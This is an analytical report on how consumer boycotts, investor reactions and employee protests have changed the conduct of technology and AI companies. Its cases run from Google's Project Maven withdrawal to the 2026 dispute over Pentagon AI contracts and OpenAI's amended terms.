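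It is hard to say how many of these changes the boycott caused. Zuckerberg said that "a threat to a small percent of our revenue" would not make Facebook change its policies, but he had an obvious reason to say so, because admitting otherwise would have invited another boycott. However, a presidential election was also approaching, and Facebook was facing criticism from many directions. Hill judges that the boycott added to the criticism that motivated the changes, which seems about as much as the evidence can support. This also fits King's finding that a boycott can matter without hurting sales.

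Facebook could also point to a milder set of demands. In 2019 the World Federation of Advertisers had set up the Global Alliance for Responsible Media (GARM), in which large advertisers and platforms agreed on standards for harmful content. Facebook cited its membership when it answered the boycotters, which let it present itself as cooperating with advertisers without meeting the campaign's demands. GARM's standards were meant to keep brands from appearing beside embarrassing content, and did not include opposition to racism, which was central to the boycott.

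The gains were also reversible. By 2025 Meta, formerly Facebook, had narrowed its definition of hateful conduct. The month-long boycott could not prevent this, because its participants had resumed advertising years earlier and had no agreement with Meta against changing its rules.

### What cancelled subscriptions cost an AI company

AI companies earn money from subscribers, businesses that use their models and governments. These customers differ in how much they pay and how easily they can leave.

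Someone who uses a chatbot for recipes and emails can switch to a rival in minutes, because several companies offer a similar product at a similar price. They may lose their saved conversations and have to learn a few new habits. Many chatbot users have never paid, so they have no money to withhold. A business that has built a model into its own software has to test a replacement, rewrite instructions that worked well with the old model and perhaps renegotiate a contract.

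We can estimate the effect of a large consumer boycott. ChatGPT Plus cost $20 a month in August 2025, according to VentureBeat's *OpenAI brings GPT-4o back as a default for all paying ChatGPT users*. If one million subscribers cancel and stay away for a year, the company loses

1,000,000 × $20 × 12 = $240 million.

If the company's annual revenue is $50 billion, roughly OpenAI's in 2026, the boycott costs it just under half of one per cent of that.

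| What happens | Lost in a year | Share of $50 billion |
|---|---|---|
| One million subscribers cancel for a year | $240 million | 0.48% |
| The same people return after three months | $60 million | 0.12% |
| They stay away, but 400,000 new subscribers join in support of the company | $144 million | 0.29% |
| One million unpaid users leave | No subscription revenue | 0% |

About 2.1 million people would have to cancel for a year to reduce revenue by 1 per cent. Campaigns such as QuitGPT, which urged people to leave ChatGPT in 2026, therefore need a very large number of cancellations to do direct financial harm. The second and third rows matter because, from the retail studies, we would expect short boycotts and offsetting buycotts.

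The calculation leaves out some costs. A fast-growing company also cares about the subscribers it would have gained, and investors may treat a wave of cancellations as a sign of slower growth. Free users who leave might otherwise have started paying. But the company also saves the computing costs of serving each user who leaves, which can be considerable for heavy users.

A single business can have as much effect as thousands of consumers. ChatGPT's Team plan cost $30 per user per month at the time, so an employer with 10,000 users at that price would pay $3.6 million a year, as much as 15,000 Plus subscribers. One purchasing manager could cancel all of it. An organiser with limited time might do better to persuade a few large employers than to recruit another 15,000 consumers, although the employers would find it harder to switch.

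### The users who got GPT-4o back

In August 2025, users quickly got OpenAI to bring back GPT-4o. On 7 August the company had introduced GPT-5 and removed the option to choose older models in ChatGPT, including GPT-4o, which some users loved. *OpenAI Reinstates GPT-4o Amid Subscription Cancellations* (Ticong, 2025) describes how complaints filled a question-and-answer session that Altman held on Reddit. One angry Reddit post received 10,000 upvotes, and some subscribers cancelled.

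By Sunday, Altman had said that GPT-4o would return, according to Platformer's *Three big lessons from the GPT-5 backlash*. On Tuesday he announced that it was back for paying users and promised "plenty of notice" if OpenAI ever removed it again. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI's Sam Altman brings back GPT-4o and boosts GPT-5 limits* reported that free users still got only GPT-5.

The evidence that public pressure caused the change is much stronger here than in most of the campaigns in this report, because OpenAI reversed a very recent decision within days and did the specific thing users had asked for. It restored the model only for paying users, which suggests that it was considering subscription revenue, though the cost of running an extra model for everyone may also explain the restriction.

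Several things made the demand easy to grant. OpenAI already had the model, so complying took little effort. Users could see at once whether the company had complied, and no rival gained from the change. A demand for longer safety testing has none of these advantages. Subscribers would struggle to tell whether the testing had happened, and most would notice only that the product arrived later.

The protest may even have worked against safety. In the Reddit post, a user wrote that GPT-4o had helped them through anxiety, depression and some of the darkest periods of their life. Altman said that people's attachment to particular AI models felt different from, and stronger than, their attachment to earlier technology. A company might reasonably want to retire a model because vulnerable people had come to depend on it, and those users would protest hardest. Some of them may have benefited from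 the model, so withdrawing it suddenly could also do harm. To decide, a company needs evidence about users' welfare, and the number of complaints is a poor measure of that.

OpenAI later retired GPT-4o. Altman had promised notice, not permanent access, so the retirement alone did not break his promise. The users had changed what OpenAI did, but only for as long as the company chose to continue it.

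### Buyers who set terms together

Business buyers can ask for more than the return of a product, because they negotiate contracts. Advertising again has the best-documented precedents. In 2017 a journalist revealed that major brands' advertisements were appearing beside YouTube videos linked to terrorist groups. Procter & Gamble, PepsiCo and others stopped advertising on YouTube until it could guarantee safer placements. According to Hill, YouTube then tightened its rules on which channels could share in advertising revenue. Procter & Gamble's boycott lasted a year and got much of the credit, but the company did not join the 2020 boycott of Facebook.

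The advertisers in 2017 wanted protection for themselves. YouTube could provide it without giving up much, because video creators bore much of the cost, and many of them found it harder to earn money. The 2020 boycotters were asking Facebook to protect other people. AI buyers will probably divide in the same way. A bank has a strong reason to demand that a model keep its customers' data private and make few mistakes. It has less reason to pay for tests of whether the same model could help someone build a biological weapon, since the harm would fall mostly on people outside the bank.

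GARM shows how buyers could turn shared concerns into lasting requirements. Its members agreed on definitions of harmful content in 2020, and the platforms submitted annual reports on their performance. AI buyers could similarly agree on a list of tests that a developer must pass, and whose results it must publish, before they will sign a contract. Each developer would then face the same requirement, so none would lose customers to a rival by meeting it.

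Joint action by buyers carries a legal risk that a consumer boycott usually doesn't. After advertisers left X, formerly Twitter, the company sued GARM and the World Federation of Advertisers in 2024 for allegedly breaking American competition law. Observers doubted that the case had legal merit, but the federation suspended GARM's activities anyway. An alliance with a small budget may be unable to afford a lawsuit even if it would eventually win. AI buyers could reduce the risk by publishing template contract terms and letting each company decide separately whether to use them, but each company would then be less sure that the others will.

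### What investors notice

Investors can penalise a company before its customers have done anything. Daily share prices are available for 342 protests against listed American companies that *The New York Times* reported between 1962 and 1990. In the 26 days around each protest, the company's shares did about 1 per cent worse on average than their usual relationship with the market predicted. The gap was 0.4 per cent for protests with no other important company news, such as a merger or an earnings announcement, in the same period.

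The subject of the protest mattered more than its size. Compared with protests on other subjects, protests over labour issues reduced returns by about 4 percentage points, and protests over consumer issues by about 5.5. The number of protesters made no detectable difference, and neither did an accompanying boycott. A plausible reason is that investors saw unhappy workers or customers as a warning about future profits, since a company needs both. If that still holds, a protest by an AI company's own researchers should worry investors more than a larger march by people who neither work for the company nor buy from it.

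Each additional paragraph in the newspaper's report was associated with a further fall of about a tenth of a percentage point. Companies that had received a lot of coverage in the previous year had smaller falls, perhaps because investors already knew their faults. Campaigns against AI companies would therefore probably have less effect, since these companies are almost always in the news.

The restaurant chain Cracker Barrel is an example of how pressure can pass from protesters to shareholders. In 1991 it dismissed its gay and lesbian employees, and activists responded with protests and a national boycott. That January, its share price fell 26 per cent further than would have been expected from market movements, although there was no evidence that sales had dropped. Shareholders eventually proposed a policy against discrimination, but change took years of further pressure despite the fall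 in the share price.

Shareholders of listed companies can put a proposal to a vote at the annual meeting. In the United States such votes are usually advisory, so a board can ignore a proposal that passes. Proposals are also hard to pass at companies whose founders hold shares with extra votes. Mark Zuckerberg controls a majority of the votes at Meta, and Alphabet, Google's parent company, has a similar share structure.

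A low vote share at a founder-controlled company can hide a lot of support. Suppose a founder holds 60 per cent of the votes and opposes a proposal for outside safety audits. If the proposal receives 22 per cent of all votes, it has lost heavily, but 55 per cent of the votes the founder didn't hold were in favour. Management does not have to give in, but it knows that most of its independent investors disagree with it, and some of them may sell their shares or refuse to support it on another matter.

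Privately owned laboratories don't face these public votes, and their shares have no daily price that could fall after a protest. Their investors may have considerable influence, but employees and customers can't see them use it. If Anthropic completes the share sale for which it has filed draft papers, outsiders will be able to see how its share price responds to its safety decisions. The price might rise after a faster release.

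### Pressure without labour or money

Some groups can't pressure a company by quitting or by withholding much money. In 2025 PauseAI, a campaign group that wants to halt development of the most powerful AI systems, protested over Google's safety reporting for its Gemini 2.5 Pro model. UK parliamentarians signed a letter raising the same issue. The protesters could hardly affect Google's revenue, but they could embarrass the company, and the parliamentarians could also raise the prospect of legislation.

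King's research gives some reason to think such groups can matter. Demonstrations and celebrity endorsements brought boycotts more press coverage, although they had no effect on share prices. Large, formal organisations also got more coverage, perhaps because journalists already knew them. Parliamentarians' names may similarly persuade an editor who would ignore a small protest. King told Northwestern's Institute for Policy Research, in *Do Boycotts Work?*, that media attention predicts success better than the number of people who sign a petition or stop buying.

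Safety reporting is a sensible target for a group with little leverage, because anyone can look up whether a company published a report and compare its date with the model's release. Publishing is also much easier for a company than postponing a model, unless the report reveals something that should have stopped the release. But a company can end the embarrassment by publishing one late report. To find out whether the pressure changed Google's conduct, someone has to keep checking, after media coverage has ended, whether complete reports for its later models appear on time.

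Keeping a campaign in the news is also getting harder. King noted in 2017 that he had never seen so many boycotts announced in so short a period, and suggested that companies might do better to wait for the public's attention to move on. A company can outlast a campaign that depends entirely on news coverage, but if large customers support the campaign, they can raise the issue whenever a contract comes up for renewal.

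## What did employee protests win before 2026, and did the gains last?

In 2018 Google employees persuaded the company to give up a Pentagon contract and promise not to build AI for weapons. Google withdrew the promise less than seven years later.

### How Google came to leave Project Maven

In September 2017 Google signed a contract to supply AI tools for Project Maven, a Pentagon programme to analyse video filmed by drones. Fortune's *Google Won't Continue Its A.I. Drone Deal With Pentagon After Staff Protests* (2018) describes the deal as part of an effort by Diane Greene, who ran Google's cloud business, to sell to the government. Google tried to hide its role behind a contractor, ECS Federal, according to The Intercept (2018).

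The news site Gizmodo revealed Google's work on Maven in March 2018, and thousands of employees signed a letter to Sundar Pichai, the company's chief executive. In the letter, which IT-Online (2018) printed, they asked him to cancel Maven and to "draft, publicize and enforce" a policy that neither Google nor its contractors would ever build warfare technology. *Over 4000 Google employees oppose development of machine-learning software*, from the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre, includes their warning that the contract would damage Google's ability to compete for talent. More than 3,100 people had signed when *The New York Times* reported on the letter, according to an extract on the website of CNAS, a think tank. The total later passed 4,000.

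Google at first defended its work on the Pentagon contract. A spokesman said that most people had signed the letter before the company could explain the project, and Google called its part "non-offensive", according to Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *'The business of war'*. In April executives debated the contract in front of staff with some of the employees who wrote the letter, but this did not calm staff. *Google Employees Resigning Over Controversial Pentagon Contract* (Gray, 2018) reported that several employees had resigned in protest by mid-May, and Android Authority (2018) later put the number at around 12.

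Nine influential Google cloud engineers also refused to build an "air gap", which would have kept government data on physically separate machines. Google needed this feature to compete for sensitive military contracts. In *Tech Worker Organizing for Power and Accountability* (2022), Boag, Suresh and colleagues think the refusal added to the pressure because managers did not want to alienate or bypass well-respected engineers.

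On 1 June Greene told staff that the contract would end in March 2019 and that there would be "no follow-on", according to The Washington Times (2018). She reportedly added that the backlash had been bad for the company. A week later Google published its AI Principles, which ruled out weapons and other technologies whose "principal purpose or implementation is to cause or directly facilitate injury to people", along with surveillance that violated international norms.

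The staff won a change of conduct and a written commitment, but not everything they had asked for. Google let the contract run out instead of cancelling it, so the work could continue for another nine months. The weapons exclusion was narrower than a ban on all warfare technology, and Pichai said Google would keep working with the military in other areas. It isn't clear that the new rule would have stopped Maven itself, since Google could have argued that the principal purpose of software that labels drone footage is to interpret video. The employees had also asked for enforcement, but Google remained the only judge of whether it was keeping its principles.

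There is fairly strong evidence that the protest caused the withdrawal. Google did one of the things staff had asked for, and the executive responsible reportedly cited the backlash. Google also had a financial reason to continue. Executives had played Maven down as a $9 million contract, but The Intercept found that they expected it to grow to $250 million a year. By comparison, fewer staff protested at Microsoft, which kept its $479 million contract to supply the US Army with headsets after about 290 employees asked it to cancel in February 2019.

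Journalists deserve some of the credit. Workers leaked details of Maven to the press and signed the letter after the story appeared, according to a summary in the *State of AI Ethics Report (Volume 6, February 2022)*. A private petition might have achieved much less. Google could also afford the concession, because even $250 million was only about 0.2 per cent of its parent company's 2017 revenue. That October, Google dropped out of the bidding for JEDI, a larger Pentagon cloud contract worth up to $10 billion. It said that the work might conflict with its principles, but also that it lacked the certifications for parts of it.

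### What had changed by February 2025

On 4 February 2025 Google removed the section "AI applications we will not pursue", which ruled out weapons, from its AI principles (Love, Solon and Alba, 2025, *Google nixes language on weapons in AI principles*). The new text promises "appropriate human oversight", due diligence and respect for widely accepted principles of international law (The Star, 2025, *Google drops pledge not to use artificial intelligence for weapons*). Employees could have checked a new contract against the old list, but the new text rules out no particular use, so Google can defend almost any contract by pointing to the oversight it has arranged.

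Demis Hassabis, who leads Google DeepMind, and James Manyika, a senior vice president, gave the company's reasons in a blog post. They described "global competition" for AI leadership in an "increasingly complex geopolitical landscape" and argued that democracies should lead, according to Jersey Evening Post (2025). The post appeared two weeks after Pichai attended President Trump's inauguration, and Fortune's *Google axes its promise not to use AI for weapons or surveillance* (2025) noted the timing in its headline.

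Competition had increased. Google gave up one early contract in 2018, but refusing military work in 2025 would have meant letting rivals build a business without it. OpenAI had dropped its own blanket ban on military uses in January 2024, and in July 2025 the Pentagon gave Google, OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI contracts worth up to $200 million each. Reis (2025) argues in *AI Workers, Geopolitics, and Algorithmic Collective Action* that governments often have more to gain from relying on powerful companies than from restraining them. A company that refuses military work therefore gives up revenue and may also lose a government's goodwill.

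Most of Google's staff probably had less leverage than in 2018. Belfield (2020), in *Activism by the AI Community*, had expected universities to train more AI specialists, which would weaken employees unless demand grew just as fast. Demand did grow for the best researchers. But getting 4,000 signatures on a letter also takes ordinary engineers, and Google's cut of about 12,000 jobs in 2023 suggested it could manage without many of them.

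Organising at Google had also become harder. After the Maven protests, the company closed many internal mailing lists and its internal social network, according to a person interviewed by Fortune (2026). It had become less tolerant of protest too. In April 2024 it dismissed about 28 people after sit-ins over its cloud contract with Israel, or about 50 by the protesters' count, according to the newsletter HR NEWS.

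Belfield offers another reason 2018 may have been unusual. He treats military use of AI as needing the consent of the government, the company's managers and its employees. In 2018 the government and the managers seem to have thought that only their own consent mattered, so the protest surprised them. By 2025 Google had had more than six years to prepare for another one.

These changes happened together, so we can't tell from Google's case alone how much each contributed. Competition and government demand gave Google more to lose by keeping its promise, and weaker employee organisation meant it would face less resistance if it broke it. Either could have been enough. By 2026 Google had gone further and signed a classified contract with the Pentagon.

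### Three other concessions

Three later campaigns also ended with a company changing course.

| | Google's AI ethics council, 2019 | OpenAI's restructuring, 2025 | Microsoft and an Israeli military unit, 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who pressed | Google employees, with outside supporters | Former OpenAI employees, academics and nonprofits | Current and former Microsoft employees |
| Demand | Remove one member | Keep the company under its nonprofit's control | End all contracts with Israel's military and government |
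| What the company did | Dissolved the whole council | Kept nonprofit control, in a changed form | Withdrew some services from one unit |
| Kind of result | Change of conduct | Written commitment, which state officials later made partly enforceable | Change of conduct |

In March 2019, Google announced a council to advise it on the ethics of AI. One of its eight members was Kay Coles James, president of the Heritage Foundation, a conservative think tank. A petition to remove her, citing her record on LGBT people and immigrants, gathered 2,556 names, according to *The Role of Workers in AI Ethics and Governance* (Nedzhvetskaya and Tan, 2021). Google ended the council on 4 April, little more than a week after announcing it. The petition was probably an important cause, but another member had already withdrawn and outsiders were criticising the choice of members. The petitioners had wanted a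 different council rather than none. Its closure left Google with less outside advice, although Google would not have had to follow the council's advice.

OpenAI began as a nonprofit, which later set up and controlled a commercial company. In December 2024 OpenAI proposed a structure in which the nonprofit would give up that control. In April 2025 former employees, legal scholars, AI researchers and others signed a public letter asking the attorneys general of California and Delaware, who supervise the nonprofit, to prevent the change. Twelve former employees also tried to submit their views in Elon Musk's lawsuit against the company. On 5 May OpenAI said that the nonprofit would stay in control, and attributed the decision to conversations with civic leaders and the two attorneys general.

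The attorneys general are the most likely cause, because they could have sued to block the plan. Musk's lawsuit also threatened it. The former employees may still have helped by explaining to officials what the company had promised its staff and why control mattered for safety. They no longer had any labour to withhold, so they sensibly appealed to people with legal power over OpenAI. When the restructuring went ahead in October 2025, the attorneys general obtained written conditions, including a role for the nonprofit's safety committee. Outsiders can enforce those conditions, although critics thought the nonprofit's control had still weakened.

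At Microsoft, the group No Azure for Apartheid had been protesting since 2024 against the sale of cloud services to Israel's military. In May 2025, the company said a review had found no evidence that the military had used its technology to harm people in Gaza. In August, *The Guardian*, working with two Israeli publications, reported that the intelligence agency Unit 8200 had stored recordings of Palestinians' phone calls on Microsoft's cloud. Protesters then occupied part of Microsoft's headquarters campus and an executive's office. On 25 September, Microsoft said a second review had found evidence supporting parts of the report, and that it had disabled some cloud storage and AI services for a unit of the Israeli defence ministry.

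The sequence suggests that the investigation mattered more than the protests alone. Employees had made the same demand for more than a year without success, and Microsoft acted within two months of the evidence being published. The protests may have made the evidence harder to ignore, and investors were asking questions too. Microsoft granted only a small part of the demand and kept its other contracts with the Israeli military. *The Guardian* reported that the unit had already moved the data and planned to use Amazon's cloud instead. If so, Microsoft's decision did not end the surveillance.

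### What researchers have counted

These cases are famous partly because the company gave something up. Three studies cover a wider range of cases, but none can be used to work out how often such protests succeed.

Belfield reviewed activism by AI researchers and technology workers from 2013 to 2019 and concluded that its success had depended on a shared culture and a shortage of AI specialists. He also cited a small British survey in which 16 per cent of people working in AI had left a company over products they thought might harm society, compared with 5 per cent of all technology workers. His review covered campaigns against autonomous weapons, efforts to promote ethics and safety, and organising inside companies. He interviewed some activists and diplomats, and compared these examples with what other scholars say makes expert groups influential and gives workers bargaining power. But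 he chose prominent cases and did not compare successful campaigns with similar ones that failed. Boag and colleagues objected that his account doesn't explain why some campaigns succeed and others fail.

Nedzhvetskaya and Tan built an archive of more than 300 collective actions by technology workers between 2010 and 2020 by searching news databases for reports that mentioned both workers and protest. Only 25 of the actions involved AI, and ten of those opposed specific contracts. The researchers sorted the workers' arguments into three kinds. Some workers said that a system harmed them personally, as delivery drivers did when an app sent them on dangerous routes. Others claimed a say over how a company used what they had made. A third group said they could see a system's dangers because they worked closely with it. The Maven letter and most protests by engineers belong in the second group.

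The archive has an English-language bias, and seven American companies account for 58 per cent of its actions. Like the boycott studies, it misses campaigns that no journalist noticed. It also misses private complaints that managers settled quietly, so a success rate based on it could be too high or too low.

Boag and colleagues studied the 139 entries labelled "ethics" by the creators of the same archive, using a later version of it. They split these into 150 actions and sorted them using the political scientist Gene Sharp's list of nonviolent tactics. Just under half, 73, were letters and petitions. The others included 13 rallies or similar gatherings, 11 protest strikes and nine new organisations such as unions. They found no strike by a majority of a company's workers.

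Boag and colleagues report that in 2017 and 2018 some campaigns won with the support of only 1 to 3 per cent of staff, and that companies then learned to put up with the bad press until a campaign ended. At GitHub, a Microsoft subsidiary, hundreds of employees and more than 700 outside developers opposed a contract with the US immigration agency ICE in 2019, but the company kept it. The claim that companies learned to wait fits Google's history, but it is a judgement from case studies, not a measured decline in how often campaigns won. The Maven campaign had broader support. Its letter had 4,000 signatories, about 5 per cent of Google's workforce if, as Boag and colleagues say, the 20,000 people who joined a walkout in November 2018 were just over a quarter of it.

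The two archive studies share much of their data, so neither can confirm the other. The archive also records separate actions rather than whole campaigns, so it is hard to trace a letter to a later concession or find out whether the concession lasted.

Tan, Luka and Mazo (2025) found in *Unlikely Organizers* that protests over social issues at a technology company made workers there more likely to organise over their own jobs six months to a year later. They think that protesting together creates solidarity among colleagues as well as conflict with management. A letter that changes no policy could therefore still bring together the people who later form a union.

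### Why concessions fade

The protest affected Google's decision to leave Maven much more than its later decisions about whether to honour the weapons exclusion. Journalists stopped covering the protest after a few weeks, but Google was tempted again whenever the Pentagon offered a military contract.

Employees who won the promise also left. If 15 per cent of the 4,000 signatories had left Google each year, a rate chosen only for illustration, about 1,350 would have remained when the company removed the exclusion. The organisers may have left at a higher rate. Meredith Whittaker, a prominent opponent of Maven, left in 2019. Employees hired after the campaign may not have known that the exclusion was a concession.

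Nobody outside Google had the job of checking whether it followed the principles it published in June 2018. Two months later, the press revealed that the company had been secretly developing a censored search engine for China, and staff had to organise another letter. Two anonymous employees who circulated it complained of "unsustainable ethics whack-a-mole" and said that individual employees could not be the only safeguard. They were right, because employees who volunteer to do this work have other jobs and can see only some of the contracts.

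A company can also weaken a promise it made voluntarily. Earlier versions of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy committed it to pause development if it did not have adequate safeguards. Under a rewrite that took effect on 24 February 2026, Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor, as Semafor reported in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*. Google had also cited competition, and in both cases the promise stopped applying in the situation where it would have mattered most.

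The rewrite added regular risk reports, which outsiders such as METR can read and criticise, so it replaced a strong promise about conduct with weaker promises that are easier to check. Anthropic's staff do not seem to have published an open letter against the change. They may have agreed with it or objected privately, and many were probably paying more attention to the company's dispute with the Pentagon, which peaked that week. Employees also had no earlier campaign to revive, because Anthropic had volunteered the pledge.

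### What a temporary promise can still do

A promise can be worth winning even if the company later breaks it. Belfield wrote in 2020 that activists had "temporarily paused, and perhaps lastingly complicated" relations between the US military and technology companies. For more than six years, Google had a published reason to turn down weapons work, which its employees could quote. Such a delay can give legislators time to act or researchers time to find a danger.

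The value of the delay depends on what other companies do in the meantime. The Pentagon continued Maven without Google, using contractors that included Palantir. Google's absence may have made the programme slower or more expensive, but no good public estimate of how much exists. If it did neither, the employees mainly kept their own work out of the project. Many of them may have wanted that, but it did little to protect people in the areas where the drones flew.

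A concession can achieve more when other companies match it. In December 2016, 2,843 technology workers pledged not to help build a registry of Muslims in the United States. Twitter had been the only large technology company to refuse publicly, but Facebook, Apple, Google, Microsoft and others then did the same. The administration never built the registry, though we can't tell whether it would have tried. In April 2018, about 50 researchers announced a boycott of KAIST, a South Korean university, over its work with an arms manufacturer. KAIST soon said it would not develop autonomous weapons. Both groups asked for a clear refusal that required little sacrifice.

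Facial recognition is a better test because companies were already selling it. In 2018 researchers showed that commercial systems made more mistakes on women and people with darker skin, and about 500 Amazon employees asked the company to stop selling its system to the police. Amazon kept selling it to them. In June 2020, during the protests over the police killing of George Floyd, IBM left the market and Amazon suspended police use for a year, then extended the suspension indefinitely in May 2021. Boag and colleagues argue that, because of years of research and activism, the companies already had a response available when public pressure suddenly increased. They also warn that without a law the sellers could return once they no longer feared a backlash.

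A later law protected part of what employees won through the Google walkout of November 2018. They were protesting against the company's handling of sexual harassment, and in February 2019 Google stopped forcing employees to take disputes to private arbitration instead of court. Google could have brought the practice back, just as it later dropped the weapons exclusion. But in 2022, after years of wider campaigning, Congress gave people the right to take sexual harassment and assault claims to court even if they had signed an arbitration agreement. For those claims, Google can no longer reverse the concession by changing its own policy.

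## What happened when staff and users opposed the Pentagon contracts in 2026?

OpenAI tightened its Pentagon contract three days after agreeing to it, following widespread criticism. Google's staff campaigned for two months, but the company then signed a classified contract with limits that look weaker. Anthropic, whose refusal staff at both companies had supported, kept its red lines and lost its military contracts.

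### From the ultimatum to the amended contract

In January 2026 the Pentagon gave its AI contractors 180 days to accept "any lawful use" of their models, according to *Why I left Google DeepMind* (Turner, 2026). Alex Turner was a safety researcher at Google DeepMind who organised some of the opposition there. Anthropic's existing contract ruled out domestic mass surveillance and fully autonomous weapons, and the company refused to remove those limits. Pete Hegseth, the defence secretary, gave it until 27 February to remove them or be designated a supply chain risk, which would shut it out of defence contracts.

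Pentagon officials said they did not intend to conduct mass surveillance or rush autonomous weapons into use. They mainly objected to a private company deciding how the government could use AI, according to Axios' *Sam Altman says OpenAI shares Anthropic's red lines in Pentagon fight*. They also feared that Anthropic would raise questions at a critical moment, which the company denied.

The two sides disagreed about whether existing law was a sufficient limit. Turner argued that it was not, because legislators wrote the surveillance laws without AI in mind. If an agency bought location records for ten million phones from a data broker, its analysts could never study them all, but a model could build a profile of every owner. A contract that allows any lawful use would permit this unless a law forbade it, while Anthropic's red line would rule it out even if it were legal.

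| Date in 2026 | What happened |
|---|---|
| 26 February | Anthropic stands by its red lines. Google and OpenAI staff publish "We Will Not Be Divided". Altman tells OpenAI's staff that the company shares both red lines. |
| 27 February | Hegseth orders the designation. Hours later, OpenAI reaches its own agreement for classified work. |
| 28 February | OpenAI publishes extracts from the agreement, and users begin deleting ChatGPT. |
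| 2 March | Altman announces extra terms. |
| 3 March | Hegseth formally determines that Anthropic is a supply chain risk. |

Altman's memo of 26 February stated a position but left him plenty of room to negotiate. He wrote that OpenAI had long opposed the use of AI for mass surveillance or autonomous lethal weapons, but also that he hoped to agree a contract for classified work. He had held meetings about it in the previous couple of days, so the negotiation had probably begun before the staff letter appeared. The letter asked the leaders of both companies to "stand together" and keep refusing the two uses. Whether OpenAI did so the next day depends on how one reads its contract.

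The number of signatures grew quickly during these days.

| Date | Total | From Google | From OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| By 27 February | About 225 | 175 | Nearly 50 |
| Undated, probably 27 or 28 February | Over 450 | Almost 400 | The rest |
| 28 February | 666 | 573 | 93 |
| 10 March | Nearly 900 | Not reported | Not reported |
| Undated, probably March | Nearly 1,000 | Not reported | Not reported |

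The first row comes from The Decoder's *Google Deepmind and OpenAI employees demand Anthropic-style red lines*, the second from Engadget and the fourth from Fortune. The exact split on 28 February comes from a small blog, Mr Branding's *Open Letter from Google and OpenAI Employees Raises Concerns* (2026), but it is consistent with the counts before and after it. The last figure, from TechRadar's *Hundreds of Google and OpenAI employees sign open letter urging limits*, may differ from Fortune's only because of rounding. OpenAI staff supplied about one in seven of the signatures on 28 February, yet OpenAI was the company that changed its contract the following week, so the number of signatures from a company's own staff doesn't explain which company changed course.

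### How many users left?

Sensor Tower, an app analytics firm, estimated that US uninstalls of the ChatGPT app rose by 295 per cent in one day. Downloads of Claude, Anthropic's chatbot, rose at about the same time. QuitGPT, the boycott campaign, claimed 1.5 million participants and later 2.5 million.

The uninstall figure is fair evidence of a sudden reaction but poor evidence of how many customers OpenAI lost, because it doesn't include the usual number of uninstalls. A rise of 295 per cent means 29,500 extra deletions if 10,000 people delete the app on a normal day, but 295,000 if 100,000 do. A one-day comparison also can't show whether people came back. Some who deleted the app may never have paid, and others may have kept their subscriptions, since deleting the app doesn't cancel them.

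The rise in Claude downloads is better evidence that people were reacting to the dispute, since they chose the company that had refused the Pentagon's terms. But someone can download Claude and keep ChatGPT, and others may have tried Claude only because it was in the news.

QuitGPT's totals are the weakest of the three. They combine cancelled subscriptions, pledges to cancel and shared posts, so one person could be counted more than once, and many of the actions counted may have cost OpenAI nothing. The upper limit on OpenAI's loss is $600 million, or 1.2 per cent of annual revenue of $50 billion, assuming 2.5 million separate people each cancelled a $20 monthly subscription for a year.

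There don't seem to be any public figures on how many of these users returned or how much revenue OpenAI lost when they left. OpenAI's later growth doesn't show either, because the company could have grown despite losing them. It would help to know how many paying customers cancelled in March compared with an ordinary month, and what share of them were paying again by the summer.

A boycott could be small relative to OpenAI's total revenue but large relative to the contract that provoked it. OpenAI's earlier Pentagon contract, awarded in June 2025, was worth up to $200 million over one year, according to SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI revises Pentagon contract to address surveillance concerns* (2026). OpenAI would lose as much if about 830,000 people cancelled their subscriptions for a year. The classified agreement may be worth a very different amount, and OpenAI may have seen it as the start of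 a much larger government business. Even so, executives could see cancellations as they happened, and may have reacted to numbers outsiders never saw.

### What OpenAI changed in its contract

On Monday 2 March, Altman said the original announcement "looked opportunistic and sloppy" (City AM, *OpenAI rewrites Pentagon AI deal following backlash*). He shared the new terms with staff before posting them publicly. OpenAI's *Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026) contains extracts from the original contract and the additions. The comparison below paraphrases them.

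| Subject | Original terms | After the additions of 2 March |
|---|---|---|
| General permission | All lawful purposes, consistent with operational requirements and established safety protocols | No change announced |
| Surveillance of Americans | No "unconstrained monitoring" of their private information, as consistent with several named laws | No intentional domestic surveillance, consistent with applicable laws |
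| Purchased personal data | Not mentioned | The department understands the limit to cover deliberate tracking with purchased data |
| Intelligence agencies | Must handle private information under named laws and for a defined foreign intelligence purpose | The department affirms that its own intelligence agencies, such as the NSA, will not use the service |
| Domestic law enforcement | Not allowed, except where the law permits it | No change announced |
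| Autonomous weapons | The model may not independently direct them where law, regulation or department policy requires human control | No change announced |
| Other high-stakes decisions | The model may not take decisions that need human approval under the same rules | No change announced |
| Technical checks | OpenAI runs the model in the cloud with its own safeguards, and its security-cleared staff stay involved | No change announced |

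The clause on purchased data is the clearest improvement. It addresses the example of the ten million phones, which the original terms might have allowed. Noam Brown, an OpenAI researcher, said it had become clear over the weekend that the original language left "legitimate questions unanswered" about new ways AI could enable legal surveillance. He thought the update dealt with those questions, but said the world should not have to rely on trust in AI laboratories or intelligence agencies, TechRadar reported.

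The new terms still leave room for argument. They forbid "intentional" surveillance and "deliberate" tracking. An analyst might use the model to search a large set of messages for a foreign agent's contacts, and the model might read messages from thousands of Americans in the process. The Pentagon could then say that it had not intentionally surveilled any of them. The phrase "consistent with applicable laws" could also mean either that the ban applies in addition to the law or that the contract bans only what the law already prohibits.

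The promise about the NSA is less firm than it appears. OpenAI says the department affirmed it, but does not include it in the new contract language it quotes. OpenAI also says on its page that work for agencies such as the NSA would need "a new agreement", while Altman wrote in a post quoted by Townhall that it would need "a follow-on modification to our contract", which sounds easier to arrange.

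The additions did not change the weapons clause, although the staff letter had treated weapons and surveillance as equally important. The clause forbids the model from directing a weapon independently, but only where another rule requires human control. If the Pentagon relaxed that rule, the clause might forbid less.

OpenAI replies that the contract refers to the laws and policies as they exist today, so later changes would not loosen it. In the published extracts, though, the only dated policy is a 2023 directive on testing autonomous systems. The rest of the contract may settle this, but outsiders can't check. OpenAI also argues that fully autonomous weapons would need a model on the weapon, and its own models stay in the cloud. This restriction is an obstacle for a drone that has to work without a connection, but it would do less to stop a model in the cloud from recommending targets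 to people who approve them in seconds.

Amodei called OpenAI's approach "safety theater", while OpenAI claimed that its agreement had more guardrails than any earlier one, including Anthropic's. OpenAI has a point about technical safeguards, because a company that runs its own model can detect or block some misuse, which a written ban alone can't do. But OpenAI would be monitoring its own customer, with a commercial reason to avoid a dispute, and it has published nothing that assigns this monitoring to an independent assessor.

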